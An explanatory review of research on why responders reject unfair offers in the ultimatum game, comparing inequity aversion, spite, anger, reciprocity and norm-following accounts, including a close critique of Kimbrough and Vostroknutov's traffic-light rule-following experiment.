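# Do moral preferences explain why people reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game?

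## The ultimatum game and the question of moral motives

The ultimatum game is an experiment in which two people must agree on how to share a sum of money. One player, the proposer, offers part of the sum to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their parts, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The players are usually strangers who never learn each other's identity, and in the standard version the proposer makes only one offer, without negotiation. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first such experiment in 1982. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, recall that it began with a grant of 1,000 German marks and Güth's wish to study bargaining in its simplest form. Thousands of experiments have followed, and the game became famous because many responders turn down the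 money they are offered.

Researchers disagree about why people reject unfair offers. Some think responders dislike ending up with less than the proposer, or want to see a stingy proposer lose. Others think many responders refuse because they believe refusing is the right thing to do.

### The prediction and what people do

In *Costly Punishment in the Ultimatum Game Evokes Moral Concern*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2017) asked people to imagine a proposer who offers a responder 25 dollars out of 100. If the responder accepts, she gets 25 dollars and the proposer keeps 75. If she rejects the offer, she gives up 25 dollars and he loses 75.

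A responder who cares only about her own money accepts 25 dollars because the alternative is nothing. She would accept 10 dollars, or 1, for the same reason. A proposer who also cares only about money, and knows that she does, therefore offers 1 dollar and keeps 99, if offers must be in whole dollars. Game theorists call this method of solving a game, which starts from the last move and works back, backward induction. The responder could announce that she will refuse anything under 50 dollars, and a proposer who believed her would do best to offer 50. But once he has offered 25, refusing would cost her 25 dollars and earn her nothing, so a proposer who thinks she cares only about money has no reason to believe the threat.

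In *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, Capraro (2018) summarizes laboratory evidence that the vast majority of offers lie between 30% and 50% of the sum, and that responders typically reject offers below 25%. The generous offers are easier to explain, since a proposer who fears rejection may offer a large share out of self-interest. Self-interest cannot explain a rejection in a one-off, anonymous game. Nor does a rejection serve the common good, as a sacrifice in a group project might, because it destroys the whole sum.

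Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the sum on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. The rejection rate is this low mainly because few proposers make low offers. Güth and Kocher report that responders accept nearly all equal splits, but that the acceptance rate falls towards zero quite quickly once offers drop below 20%. Responders are divided over an offer of 25 out of 100. In the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, 41% of 195 people who imagined receiving this offer said they would reject it, and 39% of another 66 people rejected an offer of the same proportions with 2 real dollars at stake.

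Results vary a good deal around these averages. Oosterbeek and colleagues review one study of 21 people in Peru with an average offer of 26%, and another of 11 people in Japan with an average of 51%. Rejection rates differ between studies even more than offers do. They also fall as the sum being divided grows, so responders evidently weigh their reason for refusing, whatever it is, against the money they lose by refusing.

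### A reply to one offer, or a threshold stated in advance

Experimenters record responders' choices in two ways. In the more common version, the responder sees an actual offer and accepts or rejects it. In the other, called the strategy method, she decides before she knows the offer, usually by naming the lowest amount she will accept. This amount is called her minimum acceptable offer or rejection threshold. A responder who names 30 dollars has rejected 25 and accepted 30, 40 and 50.

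A responder's threshold, the smallest offer she would accept, is useful for studying motives because it gives researchers one number per person to compare with that person's answers and choices elsewhere. Seeing her accept an offer of 50 reveals almost nothing about what she would have done with 25. In *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) collected thresholds from 819 people who played both roles with 10 cents at stake. The average offer was 4.8 cents and the average threshold just under 4, and about half of the participants would take nothing less than an equal split. The method assumes that someone who accepts 30 would also accept any larger amount. Güth and Kocher report that most responders behave this way, apart from a few who reject offers of more than half.

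The two versions give slightly different results. Oosterbeek and colleagues found responders less willing to accept when they had to decide in advance. Chen and Schonger (2025), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, give a theoretical reason why a difference is unsurprising. The two versions are equivalent if participants care only about money, but participants may care about other things too, and then the games are no longer equivalent. Suppose a responder takes some satisfaction in standing on principle. Naming a threshold of 50 lets her do so at little expected cost, since most proposers offer close to half anyway, whereas rejecting an actual offer of 25 dollars costs her 25 dollars. Emotion may have the opposite effect. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara chose the strategy method partly because it leaves less room for the anger or frustration that an actual low offer can provoke.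 The two methods can therefore give different weights to the same motives, and research on moral motives uses both.

### Social preferences and moral preferences

Economists first explained rejections by proposing that players have social preferences, meaning that they care about how money is distributed between themselves and others. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, describe such preferences as outcome-based because they depend only on who is involved and how much each person receives. These preferences include inequity aversion, which is a dislike of unequal payoffs, and spite, which is a willingness to pay to make someone else worse off relative to oneself. They also include a wish to make the total payoff as large as possible, though this can never lead to a rejection. A purely selfish player is the limiting case who gives no weight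 to other people's money.

In this literature, a person has moral preferences if she cares about doing what she thinks is right, apart from how the money ends up divided.

A dislike of having less than the proposer and a moral objection to unfair offers can lead to the same rejection. Suppose Anna and Ben each receive an offer of 25 dollars out of 100. Anna hates to be behind, and accepting would leave her 50 dollars behind the proposer, while rejecting would leave them level at zero. If every dollar of the gap bothers her as much as losing 60 cents, accepting is worth 25 minus 30 dollars to her, which is less than nothing, so she rejects. Ben does not mind that the proposer has more, but he believes it is wrong to go along with an unfair offer, and acting against that belief would bother him as much as losing 40 dollars. Accepting is worth 25 minus 40 dollars to him, so he also rejects,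 and the experimenter observes the same choice from both.

To tell Anna from Ben, the experimenter has to change something other than the payoffs. If new wording makes refusing the same offer seem less like the right thing to do, Ben may start accepting, while Anna, who attends only to the amounts, should respond as before. The experimenter can also vary how the money was obtained. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara describe a 2019 experiment by Casal and colleagues in which proposers could increase the sum at the expense of a non-governmental organisation before making their offer. Responders who knew that the proposer had done this were more willing to reject unfair offers, and Casal and colleagues concluded that people do not want to take part in an immoral transaction.

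The boundary between the two kinds of preference is partly a convention. If an egalitarian rejects 25 dollars because he thinks equal shares are just, most people would say he is acting on a moral view. But if he responds only to the payoffs, an experiment of this kind will classify him as inequity averse. Some motives fit neither kind. An angry responder reacts to what the proposer did as well as to the amounts, but she need not think that rejecting is right.

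### Four meanings of "moral"

Researchers who ask whether rejections are moral define "moral" in different ways. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, study sensitivity to social norms, or how much a person dislikes departing from what people regard as the most appropriate act. Capraro means a general wish to do the morally right thing, which he and David Rand proposed in *Do the Right Thing* (2018) to explain why people give up money to help strangers. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara mean following personal norms, a person's own standards of right and wrong in a given situation. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, mean universalization, judging an act by what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

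Social and personal norms are the easiest of these to confuse. Here, a social norm concerns what people believe others approve of, and a personal norm concerns what someone believes is right. Capraro and colleagues keep both separate from what other people actually do. The two norms often agree, but they can conflict. Suppose a responder suspects that most people would call it silly to throw away 25 dollars, but she thinks nobody should let an unfair offer pass. Her personal norm favours rejecting the offer, while the social norm, as she sees it, favours accepting. The economists Gary Charness and Arthur Schram separate norms that people follow to win their peers' approval from norms they follow to avoid a bad conscience. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov say they are sceptical of this distinction, since on their account people internalize the social standard and come to judge themselves by it.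 That would explain how a social norm can affect someone whom nobody is watching. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara accept that social and personal norms may be linked and do not try to separate the two.

Universalization is less like the other three, and the difference affects what we should expect. Under the norm that Kimbrough and Vostroknutov assume for the ultimatum game, a responder should accept roughly equal splits and reject very unequal ones. Ben is in effect the responder in their model. Accepting an unfair offer feels as bad to him as losing 40 dollars, so he rejects anything below 40. If his conscience were stronger, the lowest offer he would accept would be higher, up to half. In their model, then, a stronger moral motive leads to more rejections.

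Universalization means asking "what if everyone did as I do?" Proposers and responders make different moves, so the question has an answer only for someone with a plan for both roles. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe therefore have each player choose an offer and a threshold before learning which role he will get. Suppose a player would offer 25 and refuse anything under 40. If everyone did the same, every offer would be rejected and no one would earn anything. Universalization gives a reason not to set a threshold above one's own offer, but by itself it gives no reason to reject any offer. A finding that morality does or does not drive rejections under one definition of morality may therefore not hold under another. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe acknowledge that morality is wider than universalization. Some work also connects the definitions. Juan-Bartroli (2025), in *On Injunctive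 Norms*, derives people's judgments of what is socially appropriate from a combination of universalization and the wish for a higher payoff.

### The question as it stood in 2018

When Capraro began his work, he knew of only two studies that had looked directly for a moral influence on rejections. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had found that people who gave up more money to obey an arbitrary rule, in a task unrelated to sharing, also set higher rejection thresholds. This correlation leaves open whether regard for rules causes anyone to reject. Eriksson and colleagues had kept the payoffs fixed and changed only the wording. People used the option less often, and thought it more wrong, when it was described as reducing the other player's payoff instead of rejecting an offer. Capraro counted this as the first causal evidence, but it did not show how large the moral influence was, because people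 whose choices did not change with the wording may also have been acting on a moral view. He therefore asked whether moral preferences account for all rejections of low offers and, if not, how much they explain compared with inequity aversion.

An older line of evidence also leaves open whether people reject unfair offers because they dislike inequality or because they think rejecting is right. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say, so fear of rejection cannot explain generosity. Researchers had found that some of the people who reject low offers also give generously as dictators, which seems to point to a dislike of inequality in both games. Capraro objected that dictators give partly because they think giving is right, so people who do both might be acting on moral views in both games.

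## Dislike of inequality, spite and anger as reasons to reject

How much moral preferences help explain rejections depends on how much inequity aversion, spite and anger already explain. Of the three, economists have modeled inequity aversion in the most detail, including a formula for the lowest offer a person will accept.

### The cost of being behind

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assumed that some people are inequity averse and mind being behind more than being ahead. Two numbers describe each person. Alpha (α) is the loss she feels, in dollars, from being one dollar behind the other player, and beta (β) is the loss she feels from being one dollar ahead. The model requires that α be at least as large as β, and that β be at least 0 and less than 1. Someone for whom both are zero cares only about her own money.

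Suppose the sum is 1 and the proposer offers a share s of less than half. If the responder accepts, she has s and he has 1 − s, so she is behind by 1 − 2s. Her utility, which is the model's measure of how good the outcome is for her, is

U = s − α(1 − 2s).

If she rejects, both players have nothing, there is no gap, and her utility is 0. She therefore accepts when s − α(1 − 2s) is at least 0. Multiplying out gives s + 2αs ≥ α, and dividing by 1 + 2α gives

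s ≥ α / (1 + 2α).

The right-hand side is her rejection threshold. With α = 0.5 it is 0.5/2, or 25% of the sum. With α = 1 it is 1/3, or about 33%. Anna minded every dollar of the gap as much as losing 60 cents, so her α is 0.6 and her threshold is just over 27%. She refuses 25 dollars out of 100 but would accept 28.

The threshold rises with α but never reaches half, and at α = 4 it is 44%. The responder accepts an equal split because it leaves no gap to dislike. If offered more than half, she is ahead, but since β is below 1 she still prefers that to destroying the whole sum. The model therefore reproduces the main facts about how responders behave.

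α also determines how much the proposer must lose for the responder to be willing to give up one dollar. He must lose at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 3 dollars when α is 0.5 and 2 dollars when α is 1. Rejecting an offer of 25 out of 100 costs her 25 and him 75, which is three times as much, so a responder with an α of 0.5 is indifferent between accepting and rejecting that offer.

To match earlier ultimatum experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. On these figures, 40% of responders would refuse 25 out of 100, and in the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues 41% said they would. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Fehr and Schmidt chose the figures to fit earlier rejections. It would be stronger evidence if the same figures predicted behaviour in a different game.

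Fehr and Schmidt discuss one such game, an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière in which a single proposer made one offer to five responders at once. If several accepted, a random draw decided which of them received the offered share, and the others got nothing. A responder who refuses in this game cannot count on lowering the proposer's payoff, because someone else will probably accept. If 30% of people do not mind inequality, 83% of groups of five will include at least one such person, and the model predicts that proposers in those groups can offer nothing and still have the offer accepted. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders stated a minimum acceptable offer of zero. This is hard to reconcile with many people being like Ben, if he thinks it wrong to accept an unfair offer whatever others do. It is compatible with a milder moral view, that nobody has a duty to refuse when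 refusing achieves nothing.

### Spite and the two kinds of rejecter

A spiteful responder also prefers nothing for both players to 25 for herself and 75 for the proposer. She differs from an inequity-averse responder only in that she enjoys being ahead, so her β in the model is below zero. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist but excluded them because they would have had almost no effect on the outcomes of the games they were studying. In the ultimatum game, the formula for the lowest offer a responder will accept does not include β, so two responders with the same α will refuse the same offers, even if one dislikes being ahead and the other enjoys it.

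In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) looked at what the same people did as dictators to tell fair-minded responders from spiteful ones. They reasoned that a fair-minded person will split the money equally as a dictator and refuse unequal offers as a responder. A spiteful person will also refuse unequal offers, but will give nothing as a dictator, since that puts her furthest ahead. A purely selfish person will also give nothing, but will accept any positive offer.

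In the first study, 754 adults, a representative sample of one city's population, played the games at home. The second study repeated the games in a laboratory with 623 first-year students. Each participant divided 20 euros as a dictator and said whether they would accept each possible ultimatum offer, in steps of 2 euros. The researchers paid one participant in ten according to these choices.

They then looked at the people who refused any offer below an equal split, 45% of the city sample and 19% of the students. Among these strict rejecters, 70% in the city sample and 72% of the students gave half in the dictator game, while 17% and 15% gave nothing. People who gave half and people who gave nothing were both more likely to be strict rejecters than those who gave something in between. However, the 15% of student strict rejecters who gave nothing were fewer than twenty people.

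Brañas-Garza and colleagues call refusing unequal offers while giving nothing an unequivocal symptom of spite, but in Fehr and Schmidt's model it need not be. A dictator who gives away a dollar loses a dollar and closes the gap by two, so she gives only if her β is above 0.5. Someone who strongly dislikes being behind (a large α) but only mildly dislikes being ahead (a β of 0.3) would refuse low offers and give nothing without being spiteful, because she would take no pleasure in being ahead. The 17% and 15% may therefore include such people. The larger group, who gave half, is no easier to interpret, because dictators may give for moral reasons, as Capraro objects. The study does show that people who behave very differently as dictators refuse the same offers.

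According to the theory of strong reciprocity, an account of how human cooperation evolved, people reward kindness and punish unfairness out of a single preference for fairness. If so, people who reject low offers should also be more cooperative in other situations. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, tested this by comparing rejections with choices in three other games: the dictator game; the trust game, in which one player hands money to a second, who decides how much to return; and the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each earns more by not cooperating. They found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and prosocial behaviour in any of these games, including returning money in the trust game.

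The participants' answers to questions after the experiment suggested that they instead wanted to keep the proposer from imposing an inferior status on them. Like spite, this motive concerns rank, but it doesn't require wanting to rank above the proposer.

An average correlation of zero can also come from mixing two kinds of people, and *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment* (2017) suggests that it does. Of 453 participants, 263 rejected at least one unfair offer, and as a group they were no more prosocial than the rest. But 144 of the 263 also gave up money in another game to punish someone for how he had treated a third person. These 144 scored well above average for prosocial behaviour, so the other 119 must have scored well below it. The 144 are the most likely to have acted on a moral view, since nobody had treated them badly in the second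 game. However, they might also have punished the offender because they disliked seeing him end up with more than they had.

Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, found that adults with a record of extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory rejected unfair offers no more often than ordinary participants. If people reject offers out of moral concern, it is evidently a different concern from the one that leads people to make great sacrifices for strangers.

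### Anger and frustration

A responder who dislikes inequality gets the outcome she prefers by rejecting an unfair offer, even if she likes neither outcome, but an angry responder may not. According to *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, the two accounts differ on whether rejection is a rational way to reach a preferred outcome or a response that ignores the consequences.

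Some of the best evidence that anger leads to rejections comes from varying when responders answer. Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020), in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, review experiments in which responders accepted more low offers if they had to wait before answering, and another in which a tight time limit made them reject more. Waiting gives anger time to subside, but it doesn't change the payoffs or, presumably, anyone's principles. They also cite a 1996 study by Pillutla and Murnighan, in which responders' reported anger predicted their rejections better than how unfair they thought the offer was.

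If people reject unfair offers to express anger, they should reject fewer when they have a cheaper way to express it. Xiao and Houser tested this in *Emotion Expression in Human Punishment Behavior* (2005) with 296 undergraduates, who played in pairs for 20 dollars. In 62 pairs the game was the standard one. In the other 86, the responder could also send the proposer a written message along with her decision. The message could not affect his offer, which he had already made, and the pair never played again. When offered a fifth of the money or less, responders rejected 12 of 20 offers (60%) in the standard game and 6 of 19 (32%) when they could write. The samples are small, and the difference is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04), which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

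No theory in which responders care only about final payoffs can explain this result, because the payoffs were identical in the two versions. It is less clear what the messages expressed. Ten students sorted them into positive, negative and neutral, and 15 of the 19 responders who received low offers had written something negative. That category included "You are lucky I'm broke!", from a responder who accepted, and "Treat everyone as you want them to treat you", from one who refused. The first expresses irritation, but the second is a moral reprimand, and a person who feels obliged to protest against unfairness might well be content to do it in writing and keep the money.

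Xiao and Houser offer several explanations. Writing may make people feel better, or a rebuke may serve as a substitute punishment. It may also let a responder take the money without seeming to accept an inferior position, which is close to the motive that Yamagishi and colleagues inferred. The title of a later prisoner's dilemma study, *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, states its result, so the relief of writing is probably not enough, and the other person has to receive the message.

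Anger may also be too narrow a term for the emotions behind rejection. *A probabilistic map of emotional experiences during competitive social interactions* used a statistical model of people's feelings after an offer, and linked the decision to punish more closely to sadness, disappointment and disgust than to anger. Disappointment depends on what a person hoped for, and Aina and colleagues based their experiment on that idea.

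They define frustration as the gap between what the responder expected to earn and what she would get by accepting. The more frustrated she is, the more of her own money she will sacrifice to reduce the proposer's payoff. In their simplified ultimatum game, the proposer either chooses a default division, which takes effect automatically, or makes a greedy offer that the responder can accept or reject. Suppose the default gives her 8 euros, she thinks the proposer is 60% likely to choose it, and she plans to refuse a greedy offer. She then expects 4.80 euros, so a greedy offer of 2 euros produces a frustration of 2.80. If the default gives her 11 euros instead, she expects 6.60, her frustration is 4.60, and she should be more willing to refuse.

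The experiment, with 352 students at Bocconi University in Milan, set the responder's default payoff at 8 euros in some groups and 11 in others. In half the design, responders faced actual offers, and in the other half they decided in advance, before any offer could frustrate them. Among responders who faced an actual greedy offer, those who rejected it had put the chance of the default at 62% on average, against 42% for those who accepted, as the theory predicts. Responders also rejected actual greedy offers more often than they did when deciding in advance, at 49% against 27% with the lower default and 43% against 21% with the higher one.

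The higher default payoff, however, did not increase rejections. Aina and colleagues suggest that moral outrage may have masked the effect. When the default gave both players 8 euros, the proposer had passed over an equal split, and responders may have seen his greed as a worse violation than when the default favoured them. Moral beliefs could also explain the link between expectations and rejections, because Aina and colleagues measured expectations without manipulating them. People who believe that proposers ought to share may therefore expect them to share and reject the offer when they do not. Expectations were also related to rejections, though more weakly, among responders who decided in advance, who the theory assumes are not frustrated.

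Deciding in advance had the opposite effect to the one Oosterbeek and colleagues found when they pooled earlier experiments. Aina and colleagues think the difference may come from how the question was asked. Their responders accepted or rejected one specific offer, whereas the pooled studies asked responders for the lowest amount they would accept, which may prompt people to think about what they morally ought to accept.

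### What else the proposer could have offered

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, let the proposer keep 8 and offer 2, and varied the one other split he could choose. Aina and colleagues report that 44% of responders rejected the offer of 2 when the proposer could have split the money 5 and 5, but only 27% rejected it when his alternative was to keep 2 and give the responder 8.

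In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder's utility in both versions is 2 − 6α if she accepts and 0 if she rejects. The same people, those with an α above one third, should therefore reject in both. Spite would also lead to equal rejection rates, since the proposer's advantage is 6 either way. The difference of seventeen percentage points, more than a third of the rejections in the first version, must therefore have some other source. The 27% who still refused in the second version may well dislike inequality or the proposer's advantage, but some of them could equally have had a rule against accepting so little.

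Other experiments suggest that the source of an offer matters. In a 1995 experiment by Blount, which Aina and colleagues describe, responders rejected more often when a person had chosen the division than when a random procedure had. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game* cites evidence that people reject offers much less often when they believe a computer is making them.

Bicchieri and Chavez (2010), in *Behaving as Expected*, varied what players knew about the proposer's options to change normative expectations, meaning beliefs about what one ought to do in a situation. They conclude that both fair behaviour and judgments of fairness depend on these beliefs, so the same division can be fair in one setting and unfair in another.

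All this fits reciprocity, the wish to be kind to those who are kind and to hurt those who are not. Fehr and Schmidt describe an early model of it by Matthew Rabin, in which people judge an act by the intention behind it. An offer of 2 shows ill will if the proposer could have split the money equally, but little more than an unwillingness to take the smaller share if the only alternative was to give away 8 and keep 2. In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) found that people cared about total payoffs and the worst-off, but also that they became less willing to make sacrifices for those who would make none themselves.

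The same results fit social norms just as well. Most people think one should split equally when one can, but hardly anyone thinks a proposer has a duty to take 2 and give a stranger 8. So when that is his only alternative, offering 2 breaks no rule, and a responder who wants to uphold the rule has no reason to refuse. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso insist on distinguishing norms from reciprocity. Theories of reciprocity assume a single standard of kindness that every player shares, while norms vary with the group and the context. The more important difference here is that a reciprocal responder wants to hit back, and may even think it petty to do so, whereas a responder with moral preferences thinks that refusing is right. Changing the proposer's options in this way makes his offer look both less hostile and less wrong, so it cannot show which of these motives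 leads responders to refuse.

Fehr and Schmidt knew that intentions matter but left them out to keep the model simple. They maintained that their formula could still capture intentions implicitly. For example, α could be larger after a deliberately unfair offer than after an unavoidably unfair one. The formula would then fit the results of Falk and colleagues, but α would no longer measure only a dislike of inequality.

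### One threshold, many motives

Researchers can work out α from rejections with the formula α = t / (1 − 2t), where t is the lowest share a person accepts. Every threshold below half gives some α, whatever the person's reason for setting it. Ben, for example, refuses anything under 40 out of 100 on principle, so the formula gives him an α of 0.4/0.2, or 2. A researcher who knew only his threshold would conclude that he hates being behind enough to pay a dollar to cost the other player a dollar and a half, but the gap does not bother him. A spiteful or angry responder with the same threshold would get the same α, as would someone in whom spite and moral concern work together.

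## Rule-following and the lowest offer people accept

Ben refuses low offers on principle, while Anna refuses them because she hates being behind. One way to tell them apart is to watch how each behaves when nobody is ahead or behind. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov put people in front of a red traffic light with no other traffic. They reasoned that if someone like Ben refuses low offers because breaking a norm troubles him, breaking other rules should trouble him too, so he will tend to wait for green.

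### The cost of breaking a norm

In their model, everyone knows the norm, but people differ in how much it bothers them to depart from it. The parameter φ (phi) expresses this discomfort in money. Economists call such a model norm-dependent utility, and several had proposed versions of it before. In a later paper on the theory, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov describe people as weighing what they want to do against what they ought to do.

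For the ultimatum game, they assume that the norm is to reject any offer below half and to accept the rest. Let the sum be 2, so that half is 1, and call the offer y. A responder who accepts an offer below 1 breaks the norm, and her utility is

U = y − φ.

When the offer y is below 1, the norm is to reject it. The responder gets 0 if she rejects and y − φ if she accepts, where φ is her loss from breaking the norm, so she accepts when y is at least φ. When y is 1 or more, the norm is to accept, and she always does, because she would lose the money and φ by rejecting. The lowest offer she accepts is therefore the smaller of φ and 1.

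The sum in their experiment was 16 euros, which is eight times as large. A φ of 0.25 therefore gives a threshold of 2 euros, a φ of 0.625 gives 5 euros, and anyone with a φ of 1 or more rejects any offer below 8 euros. Ben, who refuses anything under 40 dollars out of 100, has a φ of 0.8.

Fehr and Schmidt's model also produces thresholds between zero and half of the sum, but these stay the same percentage as the sum grows, because the gap that bothers an inequity-averse responder grows with it. Suppose instead that accepting an unfair offer is as bad for a responder as losing 5 euros, whatever the sum. She then refuses offers below 31% when there are 16 euros to divide, but only those below 3% when there are 160. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people reject less often when more money is at stake, which fits a fixed cost better, unless responders think it worse to let a large injustice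 pass than a small one.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov had another reason to prefer norms to a fixed taste for equality. In dictator games the economist John List published in 2007, the apparent dislike of inequality almost disappeared when the dictator's options changed. A norm can change with the situation, so the same person can be generous in one version of the game and selfish in another with the same φ.

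The model makes no clear prediction about proposers. A proposer loses utility by straying from the equal split, but he must also guess what the responder will refuse. Even a proposer who cares nothing for the norm offers 5 euros if he expects her to refuse anything less. People with a high φ should therefore set higher thresholds but need not make higher offers. The prediction about thresholds is testable only if φ is a lasting trait, so that someone who hates breaking rules in one setting also hates it in others.

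### Waiting for green

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov measured φ with their rule-following task at Maastricht University between 2011 and 2013. Each participant starts with 8 euros and controls a stick figure that walks across a computer screen past five red traffic lights. The figure stops by itself at each light, which turns green five seconds later. The participant can press a "WALK" button to send the figure on as soon as it has stopped, whether the light is red or green.

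Every second costs the participant 8 cents. Walking takes about 25 seconds in total and costs everyone roughly 2 euros. Waiting for green at all five lights takes another 25 seconds and costs 2 euros more. A participant who never waits leaves with about 6 euros, and one who always waits leaves with about 4.

The instructions include the sentence "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." They give no reason for the rule and mention no penalty. If participants asked about the consequences of walking on red, the experimenters replied that the instructions contained all the relevant information. Participants knew that another part of the experiment would follow, but not what it would be.

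Nobody gains if a participant waits at a red light or loses if they walk through it. A person who dislikes inequality, a spiteful person and a selfish person should all walk through, so anyone who waits must have some other reason. Yet 62.5% of participants waited at every light, and the average wait was 22.5 seconds.

Some participants may have waited simply out of habit at the sight of a traffic light. The experimenters also gave 48 other people the same task without the rule, telling them only that each light turns green after five seconds. Only six of them (12.5%) waited at every light, and the average wait fell to 10.4 seconds. The stated rule therefore accounts for most of the waiting, and habit for some of it.

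The rule-following task has a low ceiling. A participant who waits at every light shows that obeying is worth at least 2 euros to her, but it might be worth 3 euros or 30. More than half of the participants therefore get practically the same score, although they might differ widely in how much they would give up to follow a norm. The model is meant to explain ultimatum thresholds of up to 8 euros.

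### Thresholds of rule-followers and rule-breakers

After the traffic light task, 138 participants played one round of the ultimatum game in 69 pairs. Each proposer divided 16 euros while the responder named the lowest offer they would accept. Proposers offered 43% of the sum on average, and responders set an average threshold of 27%, or a little over 4 euros, both of which are ordinary results.

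Across all 69 responders, waiting time and threshold were almost unrelated. The Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares how the two measures rank people, was 0.032 (p = 0.397).

A difference appeared only when Kimbrough and Vostroknutov compared the responders who had waited longest with those who had waited least. The 10% who had waited longest set an average threshold of 5 euros, compared with 2 euros for the 10% who had waited least. With seven people in each group, the difference was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.032), but a two-sided test, which also allows for the opposite result, would give a p-value of about 0.06. They made the comparison at six cut-offs, from the top and bottom 35% to the top and bottom 10%, and found a significant difference at two.

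Offers did not differ reliably between rule-followers and rule-breakers. Participants who waited longer in the rule-following task offered between half a euro and a euro more on average, but the correlation was 0.113 (p = 0.179), and only one of the six comparisons came near significance. This is consistent with the model, because proposers who care little about the norm still have to avoid rejection. Proposers who had broken the rule offered more than the strictest rule-followers gave in a separate dictator game.

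Across the whole sample in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's study, the correlation between rule-following and rejection thresholds was close to zero, and their finding of a positive relationship depends on fourteen people. In their results section, they write that rule-followers set higher thresholds than "extreme rule-breakers", but in their introduction they write more broadly that thresholds are higher among rule-followers. Later papers, including Capraro (2018), cite the study as finding a positive correlation.

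Even the comparison of extremes is hard to interpret at the upper end. If responders resembled the rest of the participants, about 43 of the 69 waited at every light, and the seven who waited longest were no more obedient than the other 36, only slower to press the button once the light had changed. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov attribute waits of more than 27 seconds to a delay of about half a second at each light. The informative group is therefore the seven at the bottom, who waited little or not at all and were willing to accept 2 euros. Because the groups at the two ends raise the overall correlation, the 55 responders in between probably showed no positive relationship.

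These results do not rule out a role for norms in rejections. With 69 responders, a sample correlation of 0.03 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to almost 0.3. Among 67 dictators, the correlation between waiting time and giving was 0.191 (p = 0.061), and those who waited longer gave more at all six cut-offs. If the true correlation among responders were as large as that, an experiment with 69 of them would have detected it slightly less than half the time. Chance could also easily produce the gap between 0.19 and 0.03 in samples of this size.

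### An alternative explanation

A reliable correlation between waiting times and thresholds could also arise because some participants want the money more than others. A student who is short of cash might walk through the red lights to save 2 euros and accept an offer of 3 euros for the same reason, even if her only impulse to refuse is anger or spite. Waiting times would then correlate with thresholds although norms played no part in the rejections.

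Kimbrough and Vostroknutov have some evidence from a public goods game against the explanation that long waiters merely care less about money. In groups of four, each player received 50 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a common account. Every token in the account paid half a token to each of the four players, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor money. If this explanation were right, long waiters should have contributed more than others in any group, but in randomly formed groups they did not.

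The experimenters also sorted some participants by waiting time without telling them. In the tenth and last round, groups of long waiters still contributed 64% of their tokens, compared with 29% for groups of short waiters. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov infer that long waiters follow a norm of contributing provided that others do. This is good evidence that the task measures something other than generosity or indifference to money. In the trust game, groups of long waiters similarly returned more of what they had received, although they sent no more. The evidence linking waiting to norms is therefore considerably stronger in these games than in the ultimatum game.

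### What people think a responder should do

The model assumes that responders know a norm of rejecting offers below half. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov later checked this with a method that Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2008). Participants read a description of a decision and rate how socially appropriate each possible act would be. Because the experimenters cannot check whether a rating is honest, they pay a bonus to participants whose rating matches the one that most others in the session gave.

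Someone who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but expects others to condemn it, does best to rate it as inappropriate. The ratings therefore measure social norms rather than personal norms. Krupka and Weber found that the ratings, combined with a simple concern for money, could predict how behaviour changed across several versions of the dictator game.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov collected ratings from 205 new participants, who could earn 8 euros for a matching rating on one randomly drawn act. The ratings showed a clear norm of equal division for dictators and proposers. For responders, raters judged 4 euros out of 16 the most appropriate threshold, but they rated all thresholds up to and including 8 euros about equally appropriate.

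This is not the norm that the model assumes. If people agreed that a responder should refuse anything below half, they would have rated a threshold of 8 euros well above one of 2. The average responder did set a threshold close to the 4 euros that raters liked best. But the ratings for 2, 4 and 8 barely differ, so a wish to do what others approve of gives a responder little reason to choose one over another, and she might as well choose a low threshold and take the money.

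Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also combined the ratings with waiting times to predict individual choices. Dictators and public goods players who had waited longer gave more weight to the norm. They found no significant effect for responders in the ultimatum game.

### Noise and disagreement

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov explain the weak result for responders in two ways. Waiting time is a noisy measure of φ, and people disagree about what the norm for responders is.

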